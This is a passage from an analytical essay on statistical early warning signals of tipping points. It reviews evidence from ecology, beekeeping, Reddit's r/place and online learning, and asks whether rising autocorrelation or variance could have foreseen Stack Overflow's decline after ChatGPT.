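They used Kendall's tau to measure whether an indicator was rising. Tau compares every pair of values in a series. It is the share of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. Take four successive autocorrelations of 0.30, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.41. The later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for a series that always rises. In the simulated fishery, the tau for autocorrelation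 was 0.944.

A high tau can arise by chance, because two neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points and the indicator therefore drifts smoothly. The last step is to find out how often this happens. The researchers fitted a statistical model with constant properties to the detrended data, used it to generate 1,000 artificial series that were not approaching a threshold, and repeated the calculation on each. At most one in 1,000 had as strong a trend in autocorrelation as the fishery, but about 7% had as strong a trend in standard deviation. By the usual 5% standard, the rise in standard deviation would not count as a signal, even with almost 1,000 observations of a system that was certain to collapse.

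### How the analyst's choices change the result

Autocorrelation estimates from short windows are noisy. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from 50 observations will typically be off by about 0.12, and one from 485 observations by about 0.04. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) recommend at least 30 to 50 observations per window in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. With monthly data, 50 observations cover about four years.

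A long window responds late. In the simulated fishery, a window that ends at the threshold still contains data from when the harvest rate was 1.8 and *r* was 0.58, so it hides much of the final slowdown. If the window is half as long as the series, only two windows fit without overlapping, so the hundreds of points on the resulting graph contain far less information than they appear to.

The flexibility of the smoothing curve also affects the result. A curve that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in the data, which inflates the autocorrelation, while one that is too flexible follows the fluctuations and removes the signal along with the trend. When Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with different windows and curves, autocorrelation rose in every case, but the trend in standard deviation turned negative with the most flexible curves. An analyst who tried only one of those curves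 would have concluded that the fishery was becoming more stable.

An analyst who tries many combinations and reports only the most striking one will produce false alarms. It is safer to report the whole range of results, as the simulation study does, or to fix the choices before looking at the data.

Missing values and outliers also distort the warning signals. Liu and colleagues deleted random values from 10,000 simulated series and found that losing even 1% of values visibly disturbed the relation between the two estimates of recovery rate. A missing value removes one observation from the variance calculation but two pairs of neighbours from the autocorrelation calculation. Filling gaps by interpolation can create correlation that was not in the original data. Outliers, such as a one-day flood of spam on a forum, tend to lower the measured autocorrelation, which makes the system look more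 resilient than it is.

### Other signals

Skewness measures how lopsided the fluctuations are. Near a threshold, recovery is weakest on the side facing the other stable state, so deviations in that direction last longer and grow larger. For a fish stock about to collapse, skewness should become more negative. It did in the simulation, but about 80% of the artificial series had a trend at least as strong, so the change was not evidence of an approaching collapse.

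Flickering occurs when large shocks push a system over the threshold and back. In a second simulation, Dakos and colleagues made the shocks five times larger and raised the harvest rate ten times more slowly. From about step 2,000 of 10,000, the stock entered the collapsed state more and more often. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the stock was collapsed most of the time. A falling standard deviation can therefore mean that a system has nearly finished tipping. Flickering is good evidence that a second state exists, but it is a late warning because the system has already entered that state.

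Slow recovery also changes spatial patterns, according to *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*. A patch of vegetation that recovers slowly by itself depends more on its neighbours, so nearby patches become more alike. Ecologists can measure this spatial correlation from a single aerial photograph, which helps when no long record exists. An online community has no physical layout, so an analyst would have to define neighbours another way, for example as topics that share many members.

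Researchers have also trained neural networks on many simulated collapses, hoping to detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, go further and predict where the threshold lies. In a model of sleep and waking with a threshold at 1.153, their predictions ranged from 1.148 to 1.169. Across six ecological and climate models, their network was more accurate than methods based on autocorrelation.

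The network that Zhuge and colleagues built needs a record of both the system and whatever is pushing it. The second record is easy to supply in a simulation, but for a community losing members to chatbots, it isn't clear what to record. They trained and tested the network on systems that do tip, so their results don't show whether it would correctly classify one that doesn't.

### When to expect a signal

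The mathematics above assumes that something pushes the system slowly towards a threshold while small shocks keep disturbing it. Measurements must also be frequent enough to catch the recovery. If an ecologist recorded the stock only at every tenth step, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7, which reflects a considerable slowing of recovery, would barely show in the record, appearing as a rise from 0.001 to 0.03.

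Many sudden changes don't meet these conditions:

| Kind of change | Possible example on a question-and-answer site | Slowing beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a threshold | Chatbots take over a few more kinds of question each year | Yes |
| Sudden shock | Most moderators resign in the same week | No |
| Chance jump | Several leading answerers happen to leave in the same month | Not necessarily |
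| Change too fast to follow | A much better chatbot reaches most askers within weeks | Usually not |
| Smooth, reversible change | Activity shrinks with demand and would return with it | Often |

A system can slowly approach a threshold that mathematicians call a bifurcation, where a gradual change in conditions alters which steady states exist. A sudden shock, by contrast, can hit a healthy system, so no analysis of earlier data could predict it.

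A chance jump has the same result, but the system's ordinary fluctuations cause it. The expected wait for such a jump grows exponentially with the strength of the system's pull relative to its noise, so jumps become much more likely as the pull weakens near a threshold. Slowing can show that the system has become vulnerable to a jump or a shock, but it can't predict either one.

Change can also be too fast for a system to follow. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) describes a population model in which the healthy steady state is always 1, but a population below a certain threshold dies out. Suppose the population starts at 0.4 and the threshold at 0.1, so the population grows. Around time 1, when the population has reached about 0.8, the threshold rises rapidly to 0.9. The population is now below the threshold, and it dies out at about time 9.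 If the threshold had risen slowly, the population would have had time to grow above 0.9 and survive.

Because the healthy state never disappears in this example, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing before this kind of collapse. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) is less categorical and cites work suggesting that some signal is possible. Yoshioka's model also reproduces the rise and fall of membership in Japan's inland fishery cooperatives between 1963 and 2023, so volunteer communities might decline in this way too. But a model whose threshold can move freely over time can fit many histories, so the fit is weak evidence that the cooperatives tipped.

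Even a slow approach to a threshold doesn't guarantee the usual signals. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of prey under increasing predation in which variance falls before the population collapses. In another model, of juveniles, adults and predators, the signals appear only in the number of juveniles, and only when the shocks affect juveniles alone. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes discuss systems that recover faster as they approach the threshold, which makes both variance and autocorrelation fall. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of system they have should therefore test for a change in either direction. Testing both directions makes false alarms more likely unless the analyst also requires stronger evidence.

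The fishery equation can also produce the opposite problem, slowing without a tipping point. If the lake could support a stock of only 5 instead of 10, the stock would have a single steady state at every harvest rate. Heavier fishing would reduce it steeply but smoothly, and lighter fishing would bring it back along the same path. Even so, *r* would climb from 0.45 at a harvest rate of 0.5 to 0.98 at a rate of 1.51, then drop to 0.58 at a rate of 2. Up to the peak, autocorrelation and variance would rise much as they do before a collapse. Rising indicators in an expert community would therefore not show whether the coming decline could be reversed.

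## How well the signals have predicted collapse in nature and online

Early warning signals have worked best in experiments on systems that researchers already expected to tip. They have done much worse on field records, where nobody can be sure that a tipping point exists. Online, the best predictions came from a program trained on thousands of earlier changes.

### Yeast in a laboratory and fish in a lake

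In the clearest success, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast on sucrose (*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*). Yeast breaks sucrose down outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar released by its neighbours, and cells in a sparse population grow more slowly. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium, which had the same effect as killing the rest. When they moved one part in 250, every population survived. When they moved between one part in 500 and one part in 1,600, dense populations survived and sparse ones died out. At higher dilutions, every population died out. By starting populations at many densities, the researchers could measure both the healthy density and the lower threshold below which a population would die out.

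They then held populations at fixed dilutions and recorded their fluctuations for five days. Closer to the tipping point, the standard deviation more than doubled, and its ratio to the mean rose more than fourfold. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to over a week, which means the daily lag-1 autocorrelation rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. The fluctuations began to grow at a dilution of about 1,000, well before the tipping point. After a day in salty medium, populations at low dilutions recovered but those at higher dilutions died out, which confirmed that the latter had become fragile. Skewness did not change consistently.

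Five days is normally far too short to estimate autocorrelation, but it was enough here because the researchers had at least 46 identical populations at each dilution, which gave them at least 184 pairs of successive days. Collecting as many from a single population would have taken about six months at one dilution. Anyone monitoring an online community has only one population to observe, and its conditions rarely stay constant for that long.

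Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the signals on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to it, while monitoring a neighbouring lake that they left alone. Adult predators in such lakes eat the fish that compete with their own young, so a growing predator population can reinforce itself. Variance and autocorrelation rose in the manipulated lake, and the signals were visible more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

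That result is encouraging, but a manager who wanted to prevent the change would have had less than a year to act, because the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. The method also required intense, continuous monitoring of the lake's chemistry, physical properties and wildlife, which may not be practical everywhere, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*.

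Boettiger and colleagues point out that researchers chose both systems because earlier work suggested they would tip the way the theory assumes. The experiments therefore show that the signals can appear in living systems, but not how often a rising signal in an unfamiliar system means a collapse is coming.

### Long records from nine lakes

Early warning signals should work well in lakes, where ecologists have studied tipping points for decades. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes around the world. They treated the two types of plankton in each lake as separate groups and first checked which groups' sudden changes looked like genuine tipping points. To qualify, a group's numbers had to jump both over time and in response to a small change in temperature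 and nutrients, and had to cluster around two separate levels. Only four of the 18 groups qualified, each in a different lake.

The researchers then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They removed trends and seasonal patterns using whichever methods produced the most correct predictions, which favored the signals. Even so, the standard procedure, which uses one series and a moving window, was right for only 29% of yearly series, worse than the 50% expected by chance. The best method combined several series and kept adding new data to its window instead of moving it. It was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data, but both margins of error included 50%.

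A machine-learning model trained on simulated tipping points did no better. One version flagged 92% of the monthly series that were about to tip, but also 80% of those that were not. Another raised few false alarms but detected only 12% of the tipping points. With 44 series about to tip and 242 others, about 17% of the first version's warnings would be correct, compared with 15% for series picked at random.

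Some of these failures may come from how the signals were tested rather than from the signals themselves. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of tipping points a best guess. They also tested individual types of plankton for warnings of changes in a whole group, and some types probably carried no information about the group. But a lake manager would face the same problems, because they wouldn't know in advance which series to watch or whether the lake had a tipping point.

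### Honeybees and the three-question test

A November 2026 study of honeybees shows more precisely where the method breaks down. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions that earlier work often ran together:

- Can the system tip in a way that produces a signal?
- Can anyone detect the signal in the data they are likely to have?
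- Does the signal predict which systems will collapse?

To answer the first question, the researchers analysed three published models of a bee colony. In each, young bees work in the hive and later become foragers, and the colony dies out if foragers die faster than a critical rate. Colonies recover from disturbances more slowly as the death rate approaches this value, so the theory does predict warning signals. But the model colonies have no second stable level to fall to. They shrink steadily towards zero as the death rate rises, and any colony with bees left would grow back if the death rate fell. Colony size is therefore a useful warning sign in itself, unlike the fish stock in the simulated fishery, which was still large just before it collapsed.

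Proverbio and colleagues simulated colonies at ten death rates and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting, statistically significant rise, however often they sampled. They found a significant rise only with about 1,600 days of data at each rate. The paper describes this as about four years, but the ten simulations together used more than 40 years of data. The simulations also left out seasonal changes, which would have made a rise even harder to detect.

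For the third question, the researchers used 2018 data from ten real hives in northern Italy. Five hives were treated against the parasitic *Varroa* mite, and all survived. Four of the five untreated hives died. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees keep a healthy hive close to 35 °C in summer, so a weakening colony might lose control of its temperature.

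The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the colonies that died from those that survived. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing:

| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Falling mean temperature did slightly better than either standard signal, but with so few hives the difference could easily be due to chance. If four colonies die and six survive, a useless indicator will typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5, and every score in the table is within that range. The study is therefore good evidence against a highly accurate signal, but it doesn't rule out a moderately useful one.

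The alarms are more discouraging than the scores. Proverbio and colleagues looked for the alarm threshold that worked best for mean temperature. With the 20-minute data, this threshold triggered alarms in all ten hives. With daily averages, it triggered them in all six hives that survived and only two of the four that died. The researchers suggest that an imperfect alert could still help a beekeeper who receives it a month early. That would be true if treatment were cheap enough to give to every colony, but a beekeeper who could treat every colony would not need an alarm.

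Several things may explain the poor results. All the hives cooled in autumn, whether or not they were dying. The random disturbances were strongly correlated over time, whereas the standard theory assumes that each shock is independent of the last. Perhaps most importantly, temperature was a poor measure of colony size. In some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell, presumably because the remaining bees could still keep the hive warm.

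### Studies that started from the outcome

Most studies of people online have started with a known event and looked for signals before it. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.67 million attempts at maths problems by 9,401 school students who later stopped using a learning platform. It found warning signals in 88.2% of the students before they stopped.

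The dataset contained only students who dropped out, so the study can't show how often the signals also appear in students who stay. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 students drop out and that signals appear in 88 of them. If signals also appear in 10% of the 900 who stay, there will be 90 false alarms, and about half of all warnings will be correct. If signals appear in 88% of those who stay, only one warning in ten will be correct, the same as choosing students at random. About 300,000 students use the platform each year, so a comparison group should be available.

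The method also gave each student many chances to trigger a warning. A student counted as showing signals if any of six indicators was unusually high (or, for one, unusually low) at two successive points. No single indicator met that test in more than 52% of students. Two of the six were the same measurement, because the study defined the return rate as one minus the autocorrelation.

The warnings were only slightly more concentrated towards the end of students' records than they would have been if spread evenly over the period when they were possible. Saqr and colleagues regard the timing as further evidence, since 78% of the warnings came in the second half of a student's record and almost none in the first quarter. But the calculation could not start until a student had answered 50 problems, and the average student answered 178, so a typical student could not have triggered a warning in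 the first 28% of the record. The second half makes up about 70% of what remains.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also produce false warning signals. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions. None was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Just before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulations as a whole.

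This happened because a stable population can collapse only through an unlucky run of losses. During such a run, each value is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the population moves far from its average, which raises the variance. These increases look like a warning in hindsight, but a forecaster who predicted a collapse at the time would usually have been wrong, because most populations that start to fall this way recover.

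Boettiger and Hastings compare this error to a mistake prosecutors make in court. In a 1968 case, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. In a large population several people may match, so this is not the probability that a person who matches is innocent. Likewise, the share of collapses that had a signal beforehand is not the share of signals that lead to a collapse. Experiments with replicates avoid the error by including every population, whether or not it collapses.

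Two older studies of social media have a similar weakness. Slater (2012), in *Early Warning Signals of Tipping-Points in Blog Posts*, analysed 11,417 posts from 102 blogs over 700 days. Experts had identified two major events in that period, a category that includes protests and uprisings. A combined indicator based on negative language gave a signal about five weeks before one event and 12 days before the other. The number of posts, which people usually count in online communities, gave a signal before only the second event. Slater notes that studies of this kind usually begin with a known tipping point and that the method would need further work before anyone could use it for prediction.

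Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, looked for the signals in 476 million Twitter messages from the second half of 2009. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the peaks in the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas. This is unsurprising because people talk about a holiday more as it approaches, and larger numbers usually fluctuate more. The signals gave no warning of the surge that followed Michael Jackson's sudden death, as expected with an outside shock. The researchers present their work as a test of whether the signals appear in such data at all.

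Even the direction of the signals can vary online. *Critical Slowing Down of Societal Anger predicts Peaks of Social Movement Activity* examines about 60 million tweets with the Black Lives Matter hashtag from 2015 to 2020. Peaks in activity were more likely after anger's autocorrelation had risen and its variance had fallen, so a monitor that required both to rise would have missed this pattern.

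### Predicting attacks on Reddit's r/place

The strongest results for online activity come from r/place, a shared canvas on Reddit where each user could change the colour of one pixel every five minutes. In 2022 more than ten million people took part over three and a half days. Groups organised to draw and defend pictures, which rival groups tried to replace. *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) describes a program trained to predict when a picture was about to change suddenly.

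The researchers counted a change as a transition if more than 35% of the picture's pixels differed from their usual colours and this share was at least six times its average over the previous three hours. For each picture, the program used 24 measures, such as the number of active users, the share of newcomers among them and how quickly they repaired damaged pixels. For most of these measures, it also used values from the previous seven hours. The researchers trained the program on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, including pictures that never underwent a transition.

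The program caught half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. It scored 0.83 on the scale used for the beehives, far above the standard indicators. The score fell to 0.69 for warnings up to six hours ahead. A version trained on all the 2022 data did only slightly worse on the 2023 event, which had different rules about colours and canvas size. These results are much better evidence than a signal found after the fact, though the 20-minute warnings were no better than guessing for 27% of the transitions.

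The 3.7% false alarm rate is per five-minute check on a picture that was not about to change, not per picture. A picture that stayed safe for a full day would go through 288 checks and set off about 11 false alarms at that rate. Falmagne and colleagues also tested a version that had to wait after each alarm before raising another, but it was less accurate.

The warning signs the program learned varied between transitions. Slow repair of damaged pixels often came shortly before a transition, as the theory predicts. But unusually vigorous defence could come earlier, and simple pictures were more at risk than complex ones. The program presumably did so much better than variance or autocorrelation alone because no single indicator would have captured all of this.

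### What carries over to volunteer communities

Yeast populations share the mechanism that makes volunteer communities fragile. Each cell benefits from the work of its neighbours, much as members of a question-and-answer site benefit when other people answer promptly. The experimenters could keep the yeast's death rate constant, whereas volunteers leave at a rate that depends on what else is available to them, and chatbots can change that within months. In the lake experiment, pressure built more slowly and researchers had an untouched lake for comparison. Chatbots reached most expert communities at about the same time, so an equivalent comparison is hard to find.

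The bee colonies are a closer parallel to expert communities, because they survive only if they replace workers as fast as they lose them. If an expert community declines in the same way, shrinking steadily towards zero without a second stable level, the number of active contributors will be a better warning than any change in how that number fluctuates. If the community has two stable levels, like the simulated fishery, the fluctuations matter more. In either case, a falling average can produce false alarms, as it did for the healthy hives and would have for English Wikipedia after 2007.

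Some of the pictures on r/place belonged to existing Reddit communities, but a transition there meant that one picture had replaced another or had been badly damaged for a while. The communities usually outlived their pictures. Attackers caused many of the changes, whereas an expert community can fail because people quietly stop coming. The surges on Twitter have even less in common with this kind of failure because they are sudden increases in activity. Students who stop practising are a better match for newcomers who stop posting, but each student's record describes one person, and a community can lose many people without collapsing if others replace them.

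The success on r/place also depended on data that nobody has for volunteer communities. Falmagne and colleagues had thousands of pictures, with every change recorded, and they learned within hours whether each prediction was right. Anyone training a similar program to predict the decline of expert communities would need comparable records from many communities that collapsed and many that shrank and recovered. They might then wait years to learn whether a warning was correct, and by then new AI tools could have changed why people leave.

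## Whether the signals could have warned of Stack Overflow's fall

No published study appears to have measured changes in variance, autocorrelation or recovery time in the activity of a Stack Exchange site or a wiki, so any answer about Stack Overflow is an inference. The honeybee study's three questions still apply: whether the site could tip in a way that produces a signal, whether anyone could have detected that signal, and whether predicting the fall would have helped.

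The nearest published test concerns open-source software projects, many of which also rely on volunteers. Jungstedt and Borovac (2026), in *Early detection of tipping points in Software Engineering*, a master's thesis, calculated the trend in each indicator for projects that died and projects that survived. A positive Kendall's tau means that the indicator rose:

| Projects | Indicator | Average tau, died | Average tau, survived |
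|---|---|---|---|
| From four software ecosystems | Variance | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| | Autocorrelation | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Whose core developers had all left | Variance | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| | Autocorrelation | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what was expected, because variance fell more in the projects that died. The thesis also tested two other indicators, making eight comparisons in total. Eight independent tests of useless indicators would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Many of the projects also had weeks with no activity, which interfered with the smoothing. The thesis is therefore some evidence against using the signals on sparse data, but we can learn little from it about a site that received thousands of questions a day.

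### Three readings of the fall

Before looking at any measurements, Proverbio and colleagues diagrammed the positive and negative influences on a single bee's health and looked for loops that reinforce themselves. Such loops can give a system two stable levels. Stack Overflow has one, because slow replies drive away askers who might have become answerers. This loop makes a tipping point possible but doesn't prove there is one. The model by Walk and colleagues, for example, has a reinforcing loop but no tipping point. In 2015 they also wrote that Stack Overflow's activity had become self-sustaining, but warned that such a state might not last.

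There are three plausible readings of what happened next, and they predict different things about the monthly counts:

| Reading | Before November 2022 | After November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback carried the site over a threshold | Slower recovery, if something was pushing the site gradually towards the threshold | The fall feeds on itself, continues even if chatbots stop improving, and ends at a low stable level |
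| ChatGPT's release was a single outside shock | No signal | A sharp drop, then a recovery or a steady lower level |
| Demand drained away smoothly as chatbots improved | A falling count at most, perhaps with some slowing | The fall keeps pace with the quality and spread of chatbots, and easy questions go first |

A single shock can't explain the whole fall. Questions fell by a larger percentage each year from 2023 to 2025, whereas the declines should shrink as a site adjusts to one shock. A shock could still have started the fall if it pushed the site below a threshold and feedback then caused the rest of the decline.

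The loss of demand fits more of the details than feedback does. Han and colleagues found that easy questions and questions about languages with larger archives declined fastest. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a similar pattern in the first six months, when posts about the most widely used languages fell most. Feedback alone doesn't obviously explain why these posts declined fastest. Feedback would explain why hard questions fell too, but so would better chatbots.

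One version of the threshold reading puts the tipping point before ChatGPT. A system whose healthy state has just disappeared can stay near its old level for a while before it drops, and Stack Overflow's slow decline after 2016 looks a little like that. But if this version is right, it would have to be a coincidence that the faster decline began within about eight weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Stack Overflow's monthly question count may be levelling off. KIberblick gives 1,019 questions for August 2026, and both September's count and October's pace were close to that. The similar counts could reflect a low stable level or a remnant of questions that chatbots can't answer. The levelling may not be real, because moderators and users are still deleting recent questions. If September's count shrinks as much as July's did in under three months, it will fall to about 790.

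The most likely account is that ChatGPT started a loss of demand that continued as chatbots improved, and that feedback made it worse by an unknown amount. Response times could help measure the effect of feedback. If it was strong, answers to questions of a given difficulty should have taken longer to arrive before the number of questions fell. If demand fell without strong feedback, answers to the remaining questions should have taken no longer than before, at least until answerers lost interest. Anyone could check this using the archive, which records when each question and answer was posted.

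ChatGPT could not have pushed Stack Overflow towards a threshold before its release in November 2022, so any earlier signal would have had to come from older pressures, such as strict moderation or saturation. At best, that signal would have shown that the site was becoming fragile, but not what would cause its fall.

### What the record before ChatGPT could have shown

Stack Overflow had about 170 months of history before ChatGPT's release. The site grew rapidly for the first five and a half years, but the signals measure fluctuations around a steady or slowly changing level, so it makes sense to start from the peak in March 2014. That leaves 105 months, enough for two separate 52-month windows. If autocorrelation was 0.5 in the first window, it would have had to reach about 0.8 in the second for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Recovery would then have taken 4.5 months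 instead of 1.4, so a doubling of recovery time could have gone unnoticed.

Daily data would be more precise, with about 3,200 observations over the same period. They might also reveal recoveries that take days and don't show up in monthly totals. But programmers ask fewer questions at weekends, and a repeating pattern of five busy days and two quiet ones has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.3 by itself. If the weekend dip became deeper relative to the random variation, perhaps because hobbyists left, measured autocorrelation would rise even without any slowing. An analyst can subtract the weekly pattern but has to let it change over the years. The yearly pattern is harder to remove because the period contains only eight Decembers.

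The pandemic could easily have produced a false signal. Questions rose in 2020, and a 52-month window ending in November 2022 includes the whole rise. Suppose that monthly fluctuations are independent of one another, and that the count is higher by two standard deviations for six months. Autocorrelation in that window would rise from 0 to about 0.24 and variance by about 40%, even though the site recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. A more flexible smoothing curve would remove this temporary rise, but it might also remove evidence that recovery really was slowing.

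The signals are harder to read after the release. The ban on AI-written answers, the dispute over enforcing it and the moderators' strike all came within nine months, so an analyst could hardly tell slow recovery from a new disturbance.

Deletions create a different problem, because today's database lacks posts that an analyst would have seen at the time. Most deletions seem to happen soon after posting. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, compared copies of the archive for 170 other Stack Exchange sites from September 2023 and April 2024. Only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers, about one in 760, had disappeared in between. The pattern may differ for Stack Overflow's questions, but waiting a few months before using a count would probably avoid most of the error. The warning would then come a few months later. Analysts can also estimate past deletions from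 gaps in post ID numbers, as Liu did.

Machine-written answers did not affect the record before ChatGPT, but they complicate any comparison of sites afterwards. Liu searched 3.8 million answers for 56 words that language models overuse. The use of these words rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words on the third of sites where people had edited answers least, and not at all on the third where they had edited most. Liu can't say how many answers were machine-written. The lightly edited sites also lost more answers overall, and human activity there may have fallen further than the counts show, because the counts include machine-written answers.

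Research on epidemics is somewhat encouraging, since case reports have many of the same faults. In the simulations in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018), most signals could predict a disease's emergence even from aggregated and misreported cases. But *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, which uses COVID-19 data, found signals only when fluctuations followed a normal distribution and conditions changed slowly, whereas ChatGPT arrived quickly.

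Analysts would also have to choose between counting new questions and counting active members. New questions are like new infections, and active members are like the people currently infected. Earlier work had used the number infected, so Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020) worked out the signals for new infections separately in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*. Nobody has yet worked out the equivalent signals for new questions.

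### The counting error

Falling counts can produce a warning signal by arithmetic alone. If people decide independently whether to ask a question, the monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its average:

| | November 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 109,120 | 969 |
| Standard deviation from chance | 330 | 31 |
| As a share of the count | 0.3% | 3.2% |
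| Variance from chance | 109,120 | 969 |
| Variance divided by the count squared | 0.0000092 | 0.0010 |

Relative variance, in the last row, rises 113-fold and raw variance falls by the same factor, although the site's ability to recover has not changed. An analyst would therefore report that the site was near a tipping point if they used relative variance, but that it was becoming more stable if they used raw variance. The same effect may explain why raw variance fell more in the dead software projects, since activity usually declines before a project dies.

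Chance variation also hides real slowing. Suppose activity truly fluctuates by 3% from month to month, with an autocorrelation of 0.8. At 109,120 questions a month, chance adds almost nothing to the variance, and the measured autocorrelation is 0.79. At 969 questions a month, chance contributes more than half of the variance. This chance variation is uncorrelated from one month to the next, so the measured autocorrelation drops to 0.37.

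A simple partial correction is to subtract the average count from the variance. If the count averages 969 and its standard deviation is 60, the variance is 3,600. Subtracting 969 leaves 2,631, so the real fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 51, or 5.3% of the average instead of 6.2%. The correction removes too little if people don't act independently, for example when a whole class posts about the same assignment.

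Stack Overflow's counting error was too small to matter before ChatGPT, rising only from 0.22% of the monthly count at the peak to 0.30% in November 2022. It matters for the site today, and for smaller sites at any time. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (Vranić, Tomašević and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Astronomy site received 644 questions in its first 180 days. That is fewer than four a day, so chance alone would make the daily count vary by more than half.

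### What a falling trend and the news already revealed

By early 2020, anyone could see that the number of questions asked each year had fallen by a fifth since 2016. That trend was reason to expect further decline, but not the collapse that followed. A signal based on slow recovery would have been useful only if it added information beyond the trend.

Falling trends are also common on large wikis, and English Wikipedia survived one, so treating every decline as a sign of approaching collapse would produce false alarms. But in Ibrahim and Zaki's data, extending the earlier trend predicted almost exactly how far Reddit's curiosity communities fell after ChatGPT's release, so no other indicator could have improved the forecast much.

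News of ChatGPT was a faster warning than any statistic. Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers within five days of its release. According to Liu, they were worried about answers that read well, were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. They weren't predicting a loss of questions, but they had noticed the new competitor before there was one full month of data. The fall in posts began about eight weeks after the release, when a 52-month window would have contained only two months of new data.

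The best case for the signals is that they might have indicated how far Stack Overflow would fall, which neither the trend nor the news could. Someone who knew in December 2022 that the site was shrinking and had a new rival still couldn't tell whether it would lose a quarter of its questions or nearly all of them. Evidence that recovery had been slowing since, say, 2019 would have been a reason to think the larger loss more likely. It is not known whether the data contain such evidence.

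### A test that could settle the matter

Analysing Stack Overflow alone would not show whether the signals work, because we would not know how often they also appear on sites that survive. The data for a larger test exist. Liu's study covers 170 sites, and *Activity Archetypes in Question-and-Answer (Q&A) Websites* (2017) had already compared 50.

Vranić and colleagues compared four closed Stack Exchange sites with active ones on the same or a similar topic. Simple counts did not reliably distinguish the two groups. For example, the Astronomy site that later closed had more active questions in its first 75 days than the one that survived. However, the surviving sites had a more stable and better connected core of members. The closed sites lasted only about six months, which is too short to calculate early warning signals over a moving window, and they had never become established, so a test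 of these signals needs mature sites that later lost their activity.

It could work as follows:

1. Researchers pick a cutoff date and choose sites by their size before it. Selecting on later size would exclude the very sites that collapsed.
2. They define failure in advance, for example as a year in which answers stay below 10% of their average for the three years before the cutoff. Sites that keep more than half count as survivors, and the rest form a middle group.
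3. One team obtains each site's data as they stood at the cutoff, from archived copies where possible, and removes the names. A second team, which doesn't know the outcomes, calculates the indicators with a window, smoothing method and counting correction fixed beforehand.
4. The rival forecast uses only each site's size and its average rate of decline over the previous three years. A second rival adds the share of questions containing code, to represent what people knew about the outside cause.
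5. The researchers check whether adding the indicators to either rival improves its predictions on sites that played no part in building the forecast.

Researchers need to define failure with particular care. An early version of Falmagne and colleagues' r/place program learned to recognise the calm periods that their definition of a transition required, rather than signs of a coming transition. If researchers defined failure as a fall from a peak, an indicator might similarly succeed just by recognising peaks.

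If 40 of 160 sites failed, a useless indicator would typically score within about 0.05 of 0.5 on the scale used for the beehives. For ten hives, that margin is 0.2. The real margin for the sites would be wider than 0.05, because a shared shock would probably make sites on related topics fail together.

The test therefore needs two cutoffs, one in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and one several years earlier, for sites that had already failed before chatbots arrived. Stack Exchange may have too few such sites, but the large wikis could supply more. If the indicators predict better than the trend only at the earlier cutoff, they can detect slow declines from within but don't help when a rival appears suddenly. If they predict better at the later cutoff, some sites were measurably more fragile than others before the shock, and a similar analysis of Stack Overflow would be worth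 doing. If they do no better at either cutoff, and the test included enough sites to detect a useful improvement, anyone watching an expert community should rely on the trend and the news.

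## What a monitor should measure and when it should raise an alarm

A falling question count shows that people are leaving a community, but not whether it is short of newcomers, of answerers or of people who correct mistakes. These shortages need different remedies, so a monitor should measure them separately. Six indicators cover most of how a question-and-answer site works:

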